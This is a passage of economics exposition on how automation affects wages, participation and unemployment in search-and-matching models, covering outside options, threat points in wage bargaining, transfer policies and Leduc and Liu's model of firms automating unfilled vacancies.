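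The baseline z of 0.319 includes benefits of 0.24. If the remaining 0.079 is the disutility of working, a 10% rise in consumption raises z to 0.327. At a given job-finding rate, the wage then rises by only 0.0005, because z has a weight of 6% in the wage. Even doubling consumption raises the wage only from 0.961 to 0.965.

The effect on participation is larger and negative. A person at home enjoys the same leisure as a job seeker, so her choice depends on whether her home production is worth more than b + βfS. When consumption doubles, this threshold falls from its baseline of 0.843 to 0.773, while the reservation wage rises from 0.922 to 0.931. Fewer people look for a job, and those who do ask for more to take one, because leisure has become more valuable relative to what pay can buy.

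Automation could raise consumption while making jobs harder to find, as the AI applicants do in *Displacement Is Endogenous*. If consumption rises by 10% and the job-finding rate f falls by 10%, with output per job unchanged, the reservation wage falls from 0.922 to 0.915 and the wage from 0.961 to 0.958. Higher consumption raises the wage and slower job finding lowers it, but job finding has a much stronger effect, so a 1.3% fall in f would be enough to cancel the effect of the extra consumption. Both changes discourage participation, because higher consumption makes leisure worth more and slower job finding makes search worth less. The threshold for home production therefore falls from 0.843 to 0.828.

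This calculation assumes that the household shares the gains from automation among all its members. If the gains go to owners of capital and displaced workers own no capital, the workers' consumption falls. They then value extra income more, so their reservation wage falls.

The consumption effect also matters for hours, because a richer worker needs more pay to accept an extra hour. With logarithmic utility and no income apart from pay, this effect exactly offsets the attraction of a higher wage, and hours do not change. Income from capital or transfers reduces hours, because it raises consumption without raising the pay for an hour of work. The economist Bharat Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, expects participation among people of prime working age to fall over about 50 years for this reason, and thinks it unlikely that most people will be unable to find jobs. The historical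 evidence he cites points more to shorter hours than to withdrawal from work, since people in Western countries worked about 40% more hours in the mid-nineteenth century than they do now, while participation has fallen much less. His forecast therefore depends on income from capital or the state reaching most households on a scale it never has before.

### Choosing an occupation

A worker who can enter several occupations compares the value of searching in each. For occupation i this is

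rUᵢ = z + βfᵢSᵢ, with Sᵢ = (yᵢ − z)/(r + λ + βfᵢ).

The best-paid occupation is not always the best choice, because jobs there may take longer to find. Suppose jobs in one occupation produce 1 and take three months to find, as in the baseline, while jobs in another produce 1.1 and take seven months to find. The first occupation pays 0.961 and the second pays 1.011, but searching is worth 0.922 in both. Unemployment in the second is almost 11%.

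The alternative occupation also enters the bargain. With several choices open, the worker's outside option is the best of them, so the wage is

w = βy + (1 − β)·max(rU₁, rU₂, x).

If automation reduces output in an occupation from 1 to 0.9 and f does not change, the wage of a worker who cannot change occupation falls to 0.867. A worker who could search in another occupation worth 0.88 a year earns 0.89. She stays while her job lasts, because it still produces more than her alternative is worth, and changes occupation when it ends.

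*The Macroeconomics of Automation* (Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues, 2021) studies participation, occupation and hours together, but its model has frictionless labour markets, without search or bargaining. Each worker's wage equals the value of what she adds to output. The results are therefore evidence about labour supply, but they do not directly apply to a model with bargained wages.

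In the model of Jaimovich and colleagues, people without a college degree differ in their ability at routine work, such as production and office jobs, and at non-routine manual work, meaning service jobs. Each person chooses one of these two kinds of work or stays out of the labour force and receives a transfer. Firms invest in automation capital, which replaces routine labour and makes college-educated workers more productive. Under the assumed preferences, a person takes a job only if it pays at least 65% more after tax than the transfer, to make up for the effort of working. Jaimovich and colleagues set the transfer at 24% of the average wage so that the model reproduces the observed participation rate. The payments that non-participants actually received in 2017 came to 17% of average earnings.

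Jaimovich and colleagues included participation because, between 1989 and 2017, the share of men without a degree who worked in routine jobs fell by 17%, while the share outside the labour force rose from 15.1% to 23.1% and the share in manual service jobs rose from 11.1% to 14.3%. The price of computing and communications equipment fell by 68% over those years. When they reduce the price of automation capital in the model by the same percentage, routine employment falls by 10%. Those who stay in routine work lose the equivalent of 9.4% of consumption, and those who leave the labour force lose 4.8%. College-educated workers, who own all the firms in the model, gain 27%.

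They then compare five policies with the same initial budget, all financed by taxes on college-educated workers. The table gives the long-run percentage changes.

| Policy | Non-participation | Manual wage | Automation capital | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining non-participants for manual work | −4.8 | −2.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Retraining routine workers for college-level jobs | −1.7 | +0.7 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
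| Basic income for everyone | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Higher transfers to non-participants | +3.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Lower taxes on workers without a degree | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Retraining for manual work increases GDP the most, but the newcomers push down the wage of existing manual workers. Those who remain in manual work lose the equivalent of 2.3% of consumption, and about one manual worker leaves the labour force for every six people the programme brings into work. Under retraining for college-level jobs, existing college-educated workers lose 1.1%, and no group without a degree loses.

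Higher transfers to non-participants reduce the supply of routine labour and raise its wage by 0.6%, so firms install more automation capital. Labour supply can therefore affect the pace of automation as well as respond to it.

The wage effects probably still hold when wages are bargained. When more manual workers compete to sell the same service, its price falls and so does y, and in the basic search model almost all of an economy-wide change in output passes through to the wage. The frictionless model has no wait for a job, so slower job finding cannot discourage anyone from looking for one. The amounts are also small. The basic income costs 0.13% of GDP a year, so we can learn little from the table about a payment large enough to live on.

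### A payment to everyone and a payment to job seekers

Comparing unemployment benefits with an unconditional transfer requires the search model, because a model without unemployment has no unemployment benefits. The next table gives the effects of paying 0.05 a year to different groups, funded from outside the labour market. It uses the baseline values and a vacancy cost of 0.039, and assumes that workers value income in proportion to its amount. The last column gives the highest value of time at home, before any payment, at which a person still looks for work.

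| Who receives the payment | Wage | f | Unemployment | Participation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.961 | 3.94 | 5.0% | 0.922 |
| Everyone | 0.961 | 3.94 | 5.0% | 0.922 |
| Job seekers | 0.962 | 3.79 | 5.2% | 0.925 |
| People outside the labour force | 0.961 | 3.94 | 5.0% | 0.872 |

A payment to everyone changes nothing in this version of the model. The worker receives it whether she works, looks for a job or stays at home, so it cancels out of every comparison she makes, including the one in the wage bargain.

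A payment to job seekers is an increase in z, so it raises the wage a little and leads firms to post fewer vacancies. Looking for work still becomes slightly more attractive, because a person who stays at home does not receive the benefit. Once vacancies have adjusted, each extra unit of benefit raises the reservation wage by

η(r + λ)/[η(r + λ) + βf],

which is 0.06 at the baseline. The same 0.05 paid to people outside the labour force moves the threshold by the full 0.05 in the other direction, about 16 times as far.

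Funding the benefit by taxing the labour force would undo most of its effect on participation. The tax would be about 0.003 a year for each person in the labour force, including the cost of the extra unemployment, and the benefit raises the value of searching by hardly more than that.

An unconditional payment affects the bargain if workers are risk averse and cannot insure themselves. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, a payment of 0.2 a year to everyone raises the wage from 0.938 to 0.945, because workers fear unemployment less when they would have 0.519 to live on rather than 0.319. The firm's margin shrinks by about a tenth, so firms post fewer vacancies. The payment also makes people richer, which lowers participation and hours through the consumption effect.

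Taxes may matter more than either of these effects. *Universal Basic Income* (Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues, 2022) compares a wide range of schemes and finds that a basic income reduces participation mainly through the taxes on work that pay for it. The second most important cause is a fall in the capital stock, because people with a guaranteed income save less against bad times. The income effect comes third.

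The two kinds of payment also differ in how they affect what displaced workers lose. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more than is good for the economy as a whole. In that model, a basic income leaves the income loss from displacement unchanged because employed and displaced workers receive the same amount. Wage insurance and severance pay go only to the displaced, so they reduce both the loss and the excess automation. Unemployment benefits also narrow the gap between having a job and losing it, but in a search model that gap is what the worker has at stake in the wage bargain. In the example that pays job seekers 0.05, the loss from losing a job falls by 4%, from 0.153 to 0.147, and the firm's gain from hiring also falls by 4%.

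## Deciding whose outside option automation changes

Automation can lower the wage by improving the firm's outside option or by worsening the worker's. The fall in the wage increases with the bargaining weight β in one case and decreases with it in the other, so a model that changes the wrong party's outside option can predict a large fall when the actual one is small.

### A one-period bargain

The difference is easiest to see in a bargain that lasts a single period, because later jobs do not come into it. The worker and the firm together produce y. Without an agreement, the worker gets z and the firm gets F, the profit it could make in that period with a machine. The joint surplus is y − z − F. The worker receives z plus a share β of the surplus, so the wage is

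w = β(y − F) + (1 − β)z.

The formula for the full model, w = β(y − rV) + (1 − β)rU, has the same form, with the yearly value of a vacancy, rV, in place of F and the reservation wage, rU, in place of z. L'Haridon, Malherbet and Pérez-Duarte (2011) point out in *Does Bargaining Matter in the Small Firm's Matching Model?* that any agreed wage in the full model must lie between rU and y − rV. In the model with F and z, the lower limit is z, which falls when the worker's alternative gets worse, and the upper limit is y − F, which falls when the machine gets better.

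If F rises by one unit, the surplus shrinks by one unit and the wage falls by β, the worker's share of the surplus. If z falls by one unit, the worker loses that unit but recovers β of it because the surplus grows by one unit, so her wage falls by 1 − β. The table starts from y = 100, z = 40 and F = 0.

| β | Initial wage | F rises by 20 | z falls by 20 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52 | 48 | 36 | 32 |
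| 0.5 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 88 | 72 | 84 | 68 |

A worker with a high β receives most of the surplus, so she bears most of the loss when a machine shrinks it. A worker with a low β earns little more than her outside option z, so her wage falls almost as much as z does. If the worker's outside option falls by 20 and the firm's rises by 20, the wage falls by 20 whatever the value of β.

The choice of β therefore partly determines which kind of automation looks important. With Mengano's US estimate of β = 0.17, a one-unit gain in the firm's outside option lowers the wage by 0.17, while a one-unit loss in the worker's outside option lowers it by 0.83.

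These figures apply when only one firm gets the machine. If every firm could earn F a year without its worker, other employers would pay less too, and reservation wages would fall. At the baseline rates, with the job-finding rate f held fixed, each unit of F would then lower the wage by 0.80 at β = 0.2, 0.94 at β = 0.5 and 0.98 at β = 0.8, so the bargaining weight β would matter much less than in the single-firm case.

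### A weaker position or a lower weight

In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, Leduc and Liu (2024) use "bargaining power" to mean a worker's bargaining position, while Wang and Wong use it to mean the Nash bargaining weight. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) measures employers' power by the gap between what workers add to revenue and what they are paid. That gap can widen because workers' bargaining position weakens or because the bargaining weight shifts toward employers.

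Suppose the wage in the example falls from 70 to 60. A machine worth 20 to the firm would explain the fall, and so would a drop of 20 in the value of the worker's alternative. β could also have fallen from 0.5 to one third, with both alternatives unchanged.

| Cause | β | Wage | Surplus | Worker's loss if the job ends | Wage gain from 10 more output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 0.5 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 5 |
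| The firm gets a machine | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| The worker's alternative worsens | 0.5 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 5 |
| The worker's weight falls | 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 3.3 |

The surplus is also the amount by which output could drop before the two sides would do better apart. The machine reduces the surplus, so a smaller drop in output would end the job. A worse alternative for the worker increases the surplus, and a lower bargaining weight leaves it unchanged. The remedy also depends on why the wage fell. A tax that took away the firm's profit from the machine would restore the wage to 70 only if the machine had caused the fall.

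The distinction is harder to see in data when the machine's value rises with output. If F is always a fifth of y and β is 0.5, the wage is 0.4y + 0.5z. Someone who estimated β from how wages respond to output, without allowing for the machine, would get 0.4. This affects how to read Mengano's conclusion that technology contributed little to the decline in workers' bargaining power. It is about the weight, so it does not contradict Leduc and Liu's argument about the firm's alternative.

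Leduc and Liu tested whether a lower bargaining weight, β, could stand in for automation in their model by switching off the automation decision and reducing β. Unemployment and vacancies then fluctuated more and wages less, as they do with automation, but the effects were substantially weaker and some responses had the opposite sign. For example, when people start to value the future more, the wage falls in the model with automation but rises in the model with the lower weight. Bargaining accounts for only part of the difference, because robots also raise productivity in the model.

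In some models, outside options and bargaining weights cannot be separated. *There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023) derives the worker's share from how quickly each side can find someone else to bargain with, so anything that makes replacement workers easier to find changes that share.

### When a threat to leave is credible

So far F has been the firm's threat point. Bargaining theorists object that this confuses what a party gets during negotiations with what it gets by leaving them.

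Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, asked when Nash's formula describes the outcome of talks in which two sides take turns making offers. They considered sides that want to agree because they are impatient or because they fear the talks will break down. In both cases the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the impatience or the risk of breakdown becomes very small, but the threat point differs. It is what each side gets during the delay in the first case, and what each would get after a breakdown in the second. An option that a party can take only by choosing to leave sets a minimum on that party's payoff, rather than serving as a threat point. This result is known as the outside option principle.

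Suppose that the worker gets 40 and the firm gets nothing while they bargain, and that β is 0.5. They split an output of 100 into 70 for the worker and 30 for the firm. The firm could earn 20 from a machine, but only by giving up on this worker, so it threatens to buy the machine unless she accepts a wage of 60. If she refuses, the firm will keep bargaining, because that earns it about 30 and the machine would earn only 20. The worker can work this out in advance, so the wage stays at 70. If the machine would earn 35, the firm would leave, so she has to accept 65 to keep the job.

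| Value of the machine to the firm | Wage if it is the threat point | Wage under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 70 |
| 35 | 52.5 | 65 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |

The two columns differ most when the machine is worth 30, which is what the firm already gets from the bargain. If AI improves steadily, the usual formula predicts that wages fall steadily, while the outside option principle predicts that they stay the same at first and then fall twice as fast. An unused machine can lower wages under either rule, so both are consistent with Arnoud's finding in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (2019) that the threat of automation reduces pay even without adoption.

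The same reasoning applies when the firm's alternative is another person. Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, considers a graduate and an employer who can produce a dollar together. They agree on a wage of 50 cents unless she can earn more elsewhere or the employer can hire someone equally good for less. An AI system that did the job for 40 cents would cap her wage at 40 cents.

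Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the principle in the laboratory and report in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) that it predicted agreements well compared with the usual formula. However, the principle depends on when a party can leave. The example assumes that a party can leave only after rejecting an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989) that the result changes if a party can leave as soon as the other side rejects its offer, as in a quick deal by telephone. Some equilibria then exist in which the threat to leave works.

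### A search model with threats of delay

Hall and Milgrom brought this argument into the search model in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain* (2007; final version 2008). They compare the wage bargain to talks between General Motors and its union. During a strike, the union draws on its strike fund and the company sells from inventory, but neither seriously considers ending the relationship for good. A law that made it more expensive to dismiss strikers would therefore leave the wage unchanged.

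In their model, the firm makes an offer, and the worker can accept it, leave, or reply with a counteroffer a day later. A day of delay gives the worker z and costs the firm γ. There is also a probability δ each day that the job disappears, leaving the worker unemployed and the firm with nothing. Let E and J be the values of the job to the worker and the firm at the wage the firm offers, and E′ and J′ their values at the wage the worker would ask for. Each side offers just enough for the other to accept:

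E = δU + (1 − δ)[z + E′/(1 + r)]

J′ = (1 − δ)[−γ + J/(1 + r)].

The worker accepts the first offer, so no delay takes place. The prospect of delay still determines what the firm has to offer.

When the rounds are short and the economy is in a steady state, the two conditions lead to a wage of

w = ½y + ½[a·rU + (1 − a)(z + γ)], with a = (δ − λ)/(δ + r),

where δ is now a yearly rate. If the job is very likely to disappear during talks, a is close to 1 and this is the usual Nash wage with β = 0.5. If the job is no more likely to disappear during talks than after hiring, δ equals λ and a is zero. The reservation wage then has no effect, and only the costs of delay count.

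Hall and Milgrom set δ at about four times the separation rate. At the baseline values this gives a = 0.71, and a delay cost of γ = 0.60 reproduces the baseline wage of 0.961. If the job-finding rate then halves, the wage falls to 0.943, compared with 0.930 under the usual bargain. So a lasting decline in workers' alternatives still lowers pay, but the fall is about 40% smaller.

Hall and Milgrom use a higher z of 0.71 and a delay cost of 0.23, or $37 a day for a worker who produces $160. In their calibration, the wage absorbs 69% of a change in the value of output, compared with 93% under the usual bargain. Firms therefore keep more of any gain and recruit more. A 1% rise in the value of output reduces the unemployment rate by about 20%, compared with about 5% under the usual bargain. The 20% response matches US data, but Hall and Milgrom chose δ to produce the match, so it is not independent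 evidence for their account of bargaining. Doubling recruitment costs lowers the response from 20% to 11.5%.

### The case for the usual threat point

The main defence of the usual formula, which takes unemployment as the threat point, is that wage negotiations do break down. In Braun's version of alternating offers, the only harm from delay is a risk that the worker returns to unemployment. With a 10% risk after each refusal and the baseline reservation wage of 0.922, the wage is 0.959 if the firm makes the first offer and 0.963 if the worker does. As the risk shrinks, both wages approach 0.961, the Nash wage under the usual formula.

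Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's survey gives a formula for cases in between. If both sides discount at rate r and talks collapse at rate δ, a firm that gets nothing during delay and F after a collapse has a threat point of δF/(δ + r). In the one-period example, if the collapse rate is four times the discount rate, a machine worth 20 gives the firm a threat point of 16, and the wage is 62.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how quickly talks collapse. In the formula for Hall and Milgrom's wage, a 10% chance of collapse each week makes *a* about 0.95, so the usual bargain is nearly right. A 10% chance each month makes *a* about 0.8. Hall and Milgrom say they know little about this probability, except that they think it is at least as high as the probability that an existing job ends. They also found no academic studies of how employers and job seekers agree on terms.

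Unemployment data do not settle whether workers treat unemployment as their threat point either. Hall and Milgrom show that this usual threat point can produce almost the same fluctuations if z is 0.93 and the worker's weight is 0.19, a calibration that follows Hagedorn and Manovskii. They reject the parameter values, rather than the threat point itself, because the values imply that labour supply is more than twice as responsive as most research finds.

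Outside conditions might also matter because employers can compete for a worker. If a second employer appears during the talks and the two bid against each other, the wage rises to the worker's full output. The state of the labour market then affects pay because it determines how often a second employer appears. Hall and Milgrom doubt that such auctions are common, since an employer usually cannot verify a rival's bid.

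The usual assumption seems easier to defend for new hires than for existing employees. An applicant who holds out for a month may well lose the job to someone else, while pay talks with an existing employee can drag on without either side leaving. In Wang and Wong's model, the firm's outside option is zero when it hires and equals the replacement value R when it renegotiates with a worker whom AI could replace. They assume that failed renegotiation leads to replacement, so R is the firm's threat point. If the firm instead had to choose to end the talks, the outside option principle would apply, and with their initial surplus of 0.609 and equal bargaining weights, a replacement value of up to 0.30 would leave the wage unchanged.

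### Choosing where the machine enters

A modeller can usually decide by asking what would happen if the worker refused the firm's offer.

If the firm could run the machine during the dispute and take the worker back afterwards, the machine's earnings belong in the threat point, even under the outside option principle. Software that answers customers' calls during a strike is an example. Some systems take months to install, so the firm's position improves as the dispute goes on. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, studied a similar problem in strikes, where firms gradually hire replacements and strikers find temporary jobs. They found that the settlement depends mainly on the long-run threat. A machine can therefore affect the settlement before it is running, if the dispute could last long enough for the firm to install it.

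If using the machine ends the match and talks rarely collapse by themselves, the machine sets a minimum on the firm's payoff. If talks collapse easily, the machine's value belongs mostly in the threat point. If the firm could use the machine and also open another position for the worker at no extra cost, the machine is not an alternative to her, and F is zero. Automation can still affect her wage through y, for instance if extra production lowers the price of what she makes.

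| Situation | Treatment of the machine | Wage if it is worth 20 | Wage if it is worth 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can run during a dispute | Threat point | 60 | 52.5 |
| Using it ends the match, and talks collapse at four times the discount rate | 80% of its value in the threat point | 62 | 56 |
| Using it ends the match, and talks do not collapse | Minimum payoff for the firm | 70 | 65 |
| The firm can use it and employ the worker too | No outside option | 70 | 70 |

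If the worker's alternative is idleness, the relevant figure is z, which automation at other firms does not change. If her alternative is another job, the relevant figure is the reservation wage rU, which depends on job finding and pay elsewhere. At the baseline values, z is 0.319 and rU is 0.922. During a dispute, she may have only z and whatever temporary work she can find, even if she could get a permanent job by leaving.

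When a worker's outside option is another job, the wage at that job also comes from a bargain. Talamàs gives the example of business graduates who ask Wall Street for a certain salary because other firms pay it, even though those firms pay it only because Wall Street does. If automation changes many employers' options at once, the model has to solve for their wages together.

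## When a firm can automate an unfilled job

In Leduc and Liu's model, a firm that fails to find a worker may fill the job with a machine instead. People who already have jobs never lose them to machines, but the option to automate still affects their pay. If wage talks fail, the firm is left with a vacancy, which is worth more if the firm might later automate it. The firm's threat point is therefore the value of a vacancy, V, rather than the replacement value R itself.

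### How automation enters the value of a vacancy

The model runs in quarters, so λ, f and q are now probabilities per quarter. A prime marks next quarter's value, and D is the factor by which firms discount income that arrives a quarter later.

At the start of each quarter, a firm with a vacancy left over from the previous quarter draws a random cost k of installing a machine. If it installs one, it gains R but gives up the vacancy. It therefore automates when k is below

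k* = R − V.

If costs are spread evenly between 0 and k̄, the probability of automation is p = k*/k̄. The machine earns a profit of π a quarter until it becomes obsolete, which happens with probability ρ each quarter, so

R = π + (1 − ρ)DR′.

A firm that does not automate posts the vacancy and looks for a worker. In the final version of the model, which Leduc and Liu set out in their appendix, the posted vacancy is worth

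V = −κ + qJ + (1 − q)D[pR′ + (1 − p)V′ − K].

The firm pays κ and fills the job with probability q. If the job stays unfilled, the firm keeps the vacancy and automates it next quarter with probability p. It automates only when the installation cost is below k*, so firms that automate pay k*/2 on average, and the expected installation cost is K = pk*/2. Automating is worth k* to the firm before installation costs, so the option to automate adds pk*/2 to the value of a vacancy that stays open.

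A filled job is worth

J = y − w + D[(1 − λ)J′ + λV′],

since the firm gets its vacancy back when the worker leaves. The worker and the firm split the surplus by the usual rule, (1 − β)(E − U) = β(J − V), which leads to a wage of

w = z + [β/(1 − β)]·[(J − V) − D(1 − λ)(1 − f)(J′ − V′)].

Here z consists of unemployment benefits and the household's cost of working. The last term appears because part of the worker's gain comes from still having the job next quarter. That part is small if she could easily find another job. For a given value of a filled job, a higher V means a lower wage.

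### Why free entry had to go

With free entry, firms would create vacancies until the value of a vacancy, V, fell to zero. The option to automate would raise V, but firms would respond by creating more vacancies until V returned to zero. The firm's threat point would therefore stay at zero however good the machines became.

The option to automate an unfilled job can raise or lower the wage, depending on how easily firms can create jobs. Suppose that in the baseline example, with free entry and a vacancy cost of 0.039, the option is worth enough to offset a quarter of that cost. Firms post more vacancies, unemployment falls from 5.0% to 4.3%, and the wage rises from 0.961 to 0.966 because workers find jobs faster. If instead labour-market tightness did not change and the yearly value of a vacancy rose by 0.01, the wage would fall to 0.951.

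Leduc and Liu choose a case between these extremes. Each potential vacancy has a one-off creation cost, which also varies at random, and firms create only the vacancies that cost less than V. If the creation costs are spread evenly, the number of new vacancies is proportional to V. When the value of automation rises, firms then create more vacancies, but they still don't create the most expensive ones, and V stays above zero.

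This assumption also changes how vacancies move over time. Under free entry, their number jumps as soon as conditions change. In Leduc and Liu's model, vacancies accumulate:

v′ = (1 − q)(1 − p)v + λN + n,

where N is employment and n is the number of new vacancies. The stock next quarter consists of vacancies that firms neither filled nor automated, jobs whose workers have left, and new positions. It adjusts slowly, as vacancies do in US data.

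### What happens in a boom

Suppose a boom raises the output of both workers and machines by 1% and then fades by about 6% a quarter, the rate Leduc and Liu estimated in their 2020 version. Before the boom, a machine in that version produces 1 a quarter and costs 0.98 to run. The boom therefore raises its profit by half, from 0.02 to 0.03, and raises R from 0.50 to about 0.61 of a quarter's output. Much of the mechanism's strength comes from this thin profit margin, which Leduc and Liu set rather than estimated.

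The boom raises both V and R, so automation becomes more likely only if R rises by more than V, as it does in the 2020 version. The higher V leads firms to create more vacancies, so hiring increases and unemployment falls.

To see what happens to the wage, subtract V from the value of a filled job:

J − V = y − w − (V − DV′) + D(1 − λ)(J′ − V′).

The term V − DV′ is what the firm gives up by keeping the position occupied for a quarter. This is tiny when conditions are steady. The 2020 calibration implies that a vacancy is worth 0.078 of a quarter's output, or about one week's, so with D = 0.99 the firm gives up less than 0.1% of a quarter's output. In the baseline example, a vacancy of that value would lower the wage only from 0.961 to 0.960.

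The term is larger during a boom that firms expect to fade, because a vacancy is worth more now than it will be later. A firm that hires a worker may miss the best time to automate. With the baseline rates and the job-finding rate held fixed, a boom that raises V by half would raise the wage by 0.0065, compared with 0.0090 if V did not change, so the firm would keep more of the extra output.

The threat of automation thus makes wages less responsive to booms but has little effect on their average level. A permanent improvement in machines would raise V without leading firms to expect a later fall, so its effect on the wage through V − DV′ would be small. If firms expected machines to keep improving, V′ could exceed V by enough to make V − DV′ negative, which would raise the current wage.

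The boom also raises output per worker by more than the original 1%, because firms install more machines. Meanwhile, wages rise less than usual, so the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, falls.

### Jobs created and jobs displaced

When a firm automates a vacancy, workers have one fewer job to apply for, which works against the extra job creation from a higher vacancy value, V.

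In the 2020 calibration, firms fill 71 of every 100 vacancies with workers during the quarter and automate about 7 of the remaining 29 at the start of the next. In a steady state, firms create as many new vacancies as they automate. Machines last much longer than jobs, so this small flow is enough for them to produce 24% of output.

Leduc and Liu find that job creation outweighs displacement when search frictions are large enough. In the 2020 benchmark, an improvement in machines that leaves workers' productivity unchanged reduces unemployment. When they halve the cost of posting vacancies and raise the separation rate from 10% to 50% a quarter, the same improvement raises unemployment. At a separation rate of 80%, even a boom that makes workers more productive raises unemployment.

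Their explanation is that firms think further ahead when hiring leads to a lasting match. If firms hired workers afresh every quarter, the chance of automating a job later would give them no reason to create it now, and automation would only displace workers. But this test changes how long jobs last as well as the cost of hiring. A job that ends with 50% probability each quarter lasts two quarters on average, instead of ten, so the result does not show that cheaper recruitment alone would make machines destroy more jobs than they create.

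### Fitting the model to US data

The 2020 version uses quarterly US data from 1985 to 2018 on unemployment, vacancies, real wage growth and growth in output per worker. Fluctuations in the model come from shocks to the productivity of workers and machines together, the productivity of machines alone, the separation rate, and how much people value the future.

Leduc and Liu fix some parameters in advance, including a bargaining weight of β = 0.5 and unemployment benefits of 0.25. They then estimate the range of automation and creation costs, and the size and persistence of the shocks, using Bayesian methods, which combine initial assumptions about plausible values with the data.

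The next table gives the standard deviations of tightness and wages in that version. To measure the effect of automation, Leduc and Liu hold the automation variables at their long-run levels and switch off shocks to machines. The economy still has machines, but the threat of automation no longer rises in booms and falls in recessions.

| Version of the model | Tightness | Wage | Tightness relative to wage |
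|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1.159 | 0.029 | 39.5 |
| Automation held constant | 0.298 | 0.031 | 9.6 |
| Low search frictions | 0.990 | 0.034 | 29.5 |

The benchmark ratio matches the data because Leduc and Liu estimated the model to fit these series, so the comparison with the second row is more informative. There, without changes in automation, the ratio is 76% lower. Almost all of the difference comes from tightness, since wages are only about 6% more volatile than in the first row. The threat of automation therefore matters much more for hiring than for the overall volatility of pay.

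The estimated effect has shrunk as the model has changed. In the 2023 version, Leduc and Liu find that the ratio would be 36% lower without the automation threat. Two changes to the equations probably contributed. The 2020 version left the installation cost K out of the value of a vacancy, which doubles the value of the option when costs are spread evenly. It also treated worker-made and machine-made goods as identical. In the final version they are imperfect substitutes, so extra machine output lowers its own price and a boom raises the value of machines by less.

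In the first version of the paper, from March 2019, Leduc and Liu used data going back to 1964 and attributed about 20% of the fluctuations in unemployment to shocks to machines. In the 2020 version, these shocks account for 1% of the fluctuations in unemployment, but 32% of the variation in productivity growth and 37% of the variation in wage growth. Automation in that version affects unemployment mainly by amplifying other shocks.

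The earlier versions contain the most striking estimates of automation's effect on workers. The 2020 version implies that, from 2013 to 2018, automation reduced cumulative real wage growth by roughly 10% and lowered the unemployment rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, estimate that the labour share would have been about 59.5% at the end of 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average. The actual share was about 56%, down from 63% in 2000, so automation would account for half of the decline. All three estimates predate the correction for installation costs, and the corrected model might give smaller ones.

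The timing of the decline also fits the model poorly. About half of the fall in the labour share took place during the Great Recession, but the model implies that the threat of automation weakens in a recession and the labour share rises. Other downturns may work differently. Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?*, find that uncertainty about workers encourages automation, all else equal, but also reduces demand and so the value of investing in machines.

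The 2023 version accounts for two longer-term changes in the US labour market. Tightness has become more volatile since the 2000s, and wages have followed productivity less closely. Both are consistent with a growing threat of automation, though other changes in wage setting could also have weakened the link between pay and productivity.

### Higher benefits or a lower bargaining weight

Economists already had simpler ways to make unemployment more volatile in a search model, such as raising the value of being out of work or reducing the worker's share of the surplus, β. In the final version of their paper, Leduc and Liu compare automation with both by holding the probability of automation constant and either raising unemployment benefits or lowering β.

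In the 2020 version, lowering the bargaining weight β from 0.5 to 0.25 is a poor substitute for automation and can move the labour share in the wrong direction. When people start to value the future more, firms in the benchmark install machines, productivity rises and the labour share falls. With the lower β and no change in automation, the same shift leaves productivity unchanged and raises the labour share.

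In the baseline example's 1% boom, with the job-finding rate held fixed, the wage rises by 0.0090 in the standard model. Halving β reduces this increase to 0.0075, while a 50% rise in V reduces it to 0.0065. With V unchanged, β would have to fall to 0.17 to have the same effect as that rise in V.

Higher benefits shrink the surplus, which makes hiring respond more strongly to output, as in the basic model. But if the job-finding rate stays the same, the wage still rises by 0.0090 whatever the value of z. Higher benefits can therefore reproduce larger swings in employment, but not the way a rising V holds back wages in a boom or the additional output from new machines.

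### Automating jobs that people already hold

Leduc and Liu also consider a version in which firms can replace existing workers. A firm then compares the machine with the value of the filled job, so the threshold becomes R − J. Employment follows

N′ = (1 − λ)(1 − p)N + m,

where m is the number of new matches. Automation now ends jobs in the same way as a higher separation rate.

The option to automate also affects the wage bargain differently. A firm can automate the job only after filling it, so the option is part of the value of a filled job, J, instead of the value of a vacancy, V. The option increases the surplus that the worker shares through her wage, so she is paid partly for filling a job that the firm may later automate. The wage condition in the appendix leaves out her risk of losing the job to a machine. Including this risk would raise her current pay further, because she would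 need to receive the same gain over a shorter expected time in the job.

In the 2020 version, this model fits the data much worse than the benchmark, with a log data density (a measure of fit) of 1,026 compared with 1,259. The main reason is that a boom in the model leads firms to replace workers, so unemployment and vacancies rise together, whereas in US data they usually move in opposite directions. The comparison is good evidence about how automation affected the labour market between 1985 and 2018, but it cannot rule out that newer technology will replace people in existing jobs.

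### When machines need skilled workers

In another variant, machines replace less skilled workers but need skilled workers to operate them. Skilled workers receive 68% of the revenue from automated production, and Leduc and Liu set the average skilled wage 55% above that of less skilled workers. Only less skilled workers search for jobs and bargain over pay. The number of skilled workers is fixed, so each additional machine leaves fewer of them per machine and adds less output than the one before.

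In this variant, better machines raise the skilled wage by up to about 3% and the less skilled wage by at most about 0.3%, so the wage gap widens. Unemployment rises slightly instead of falling. One likely reason is that the shortage of skilled workers limits the value of additional machines. The option to automate then adds less to the value of a vacancy, which weakens job creation.

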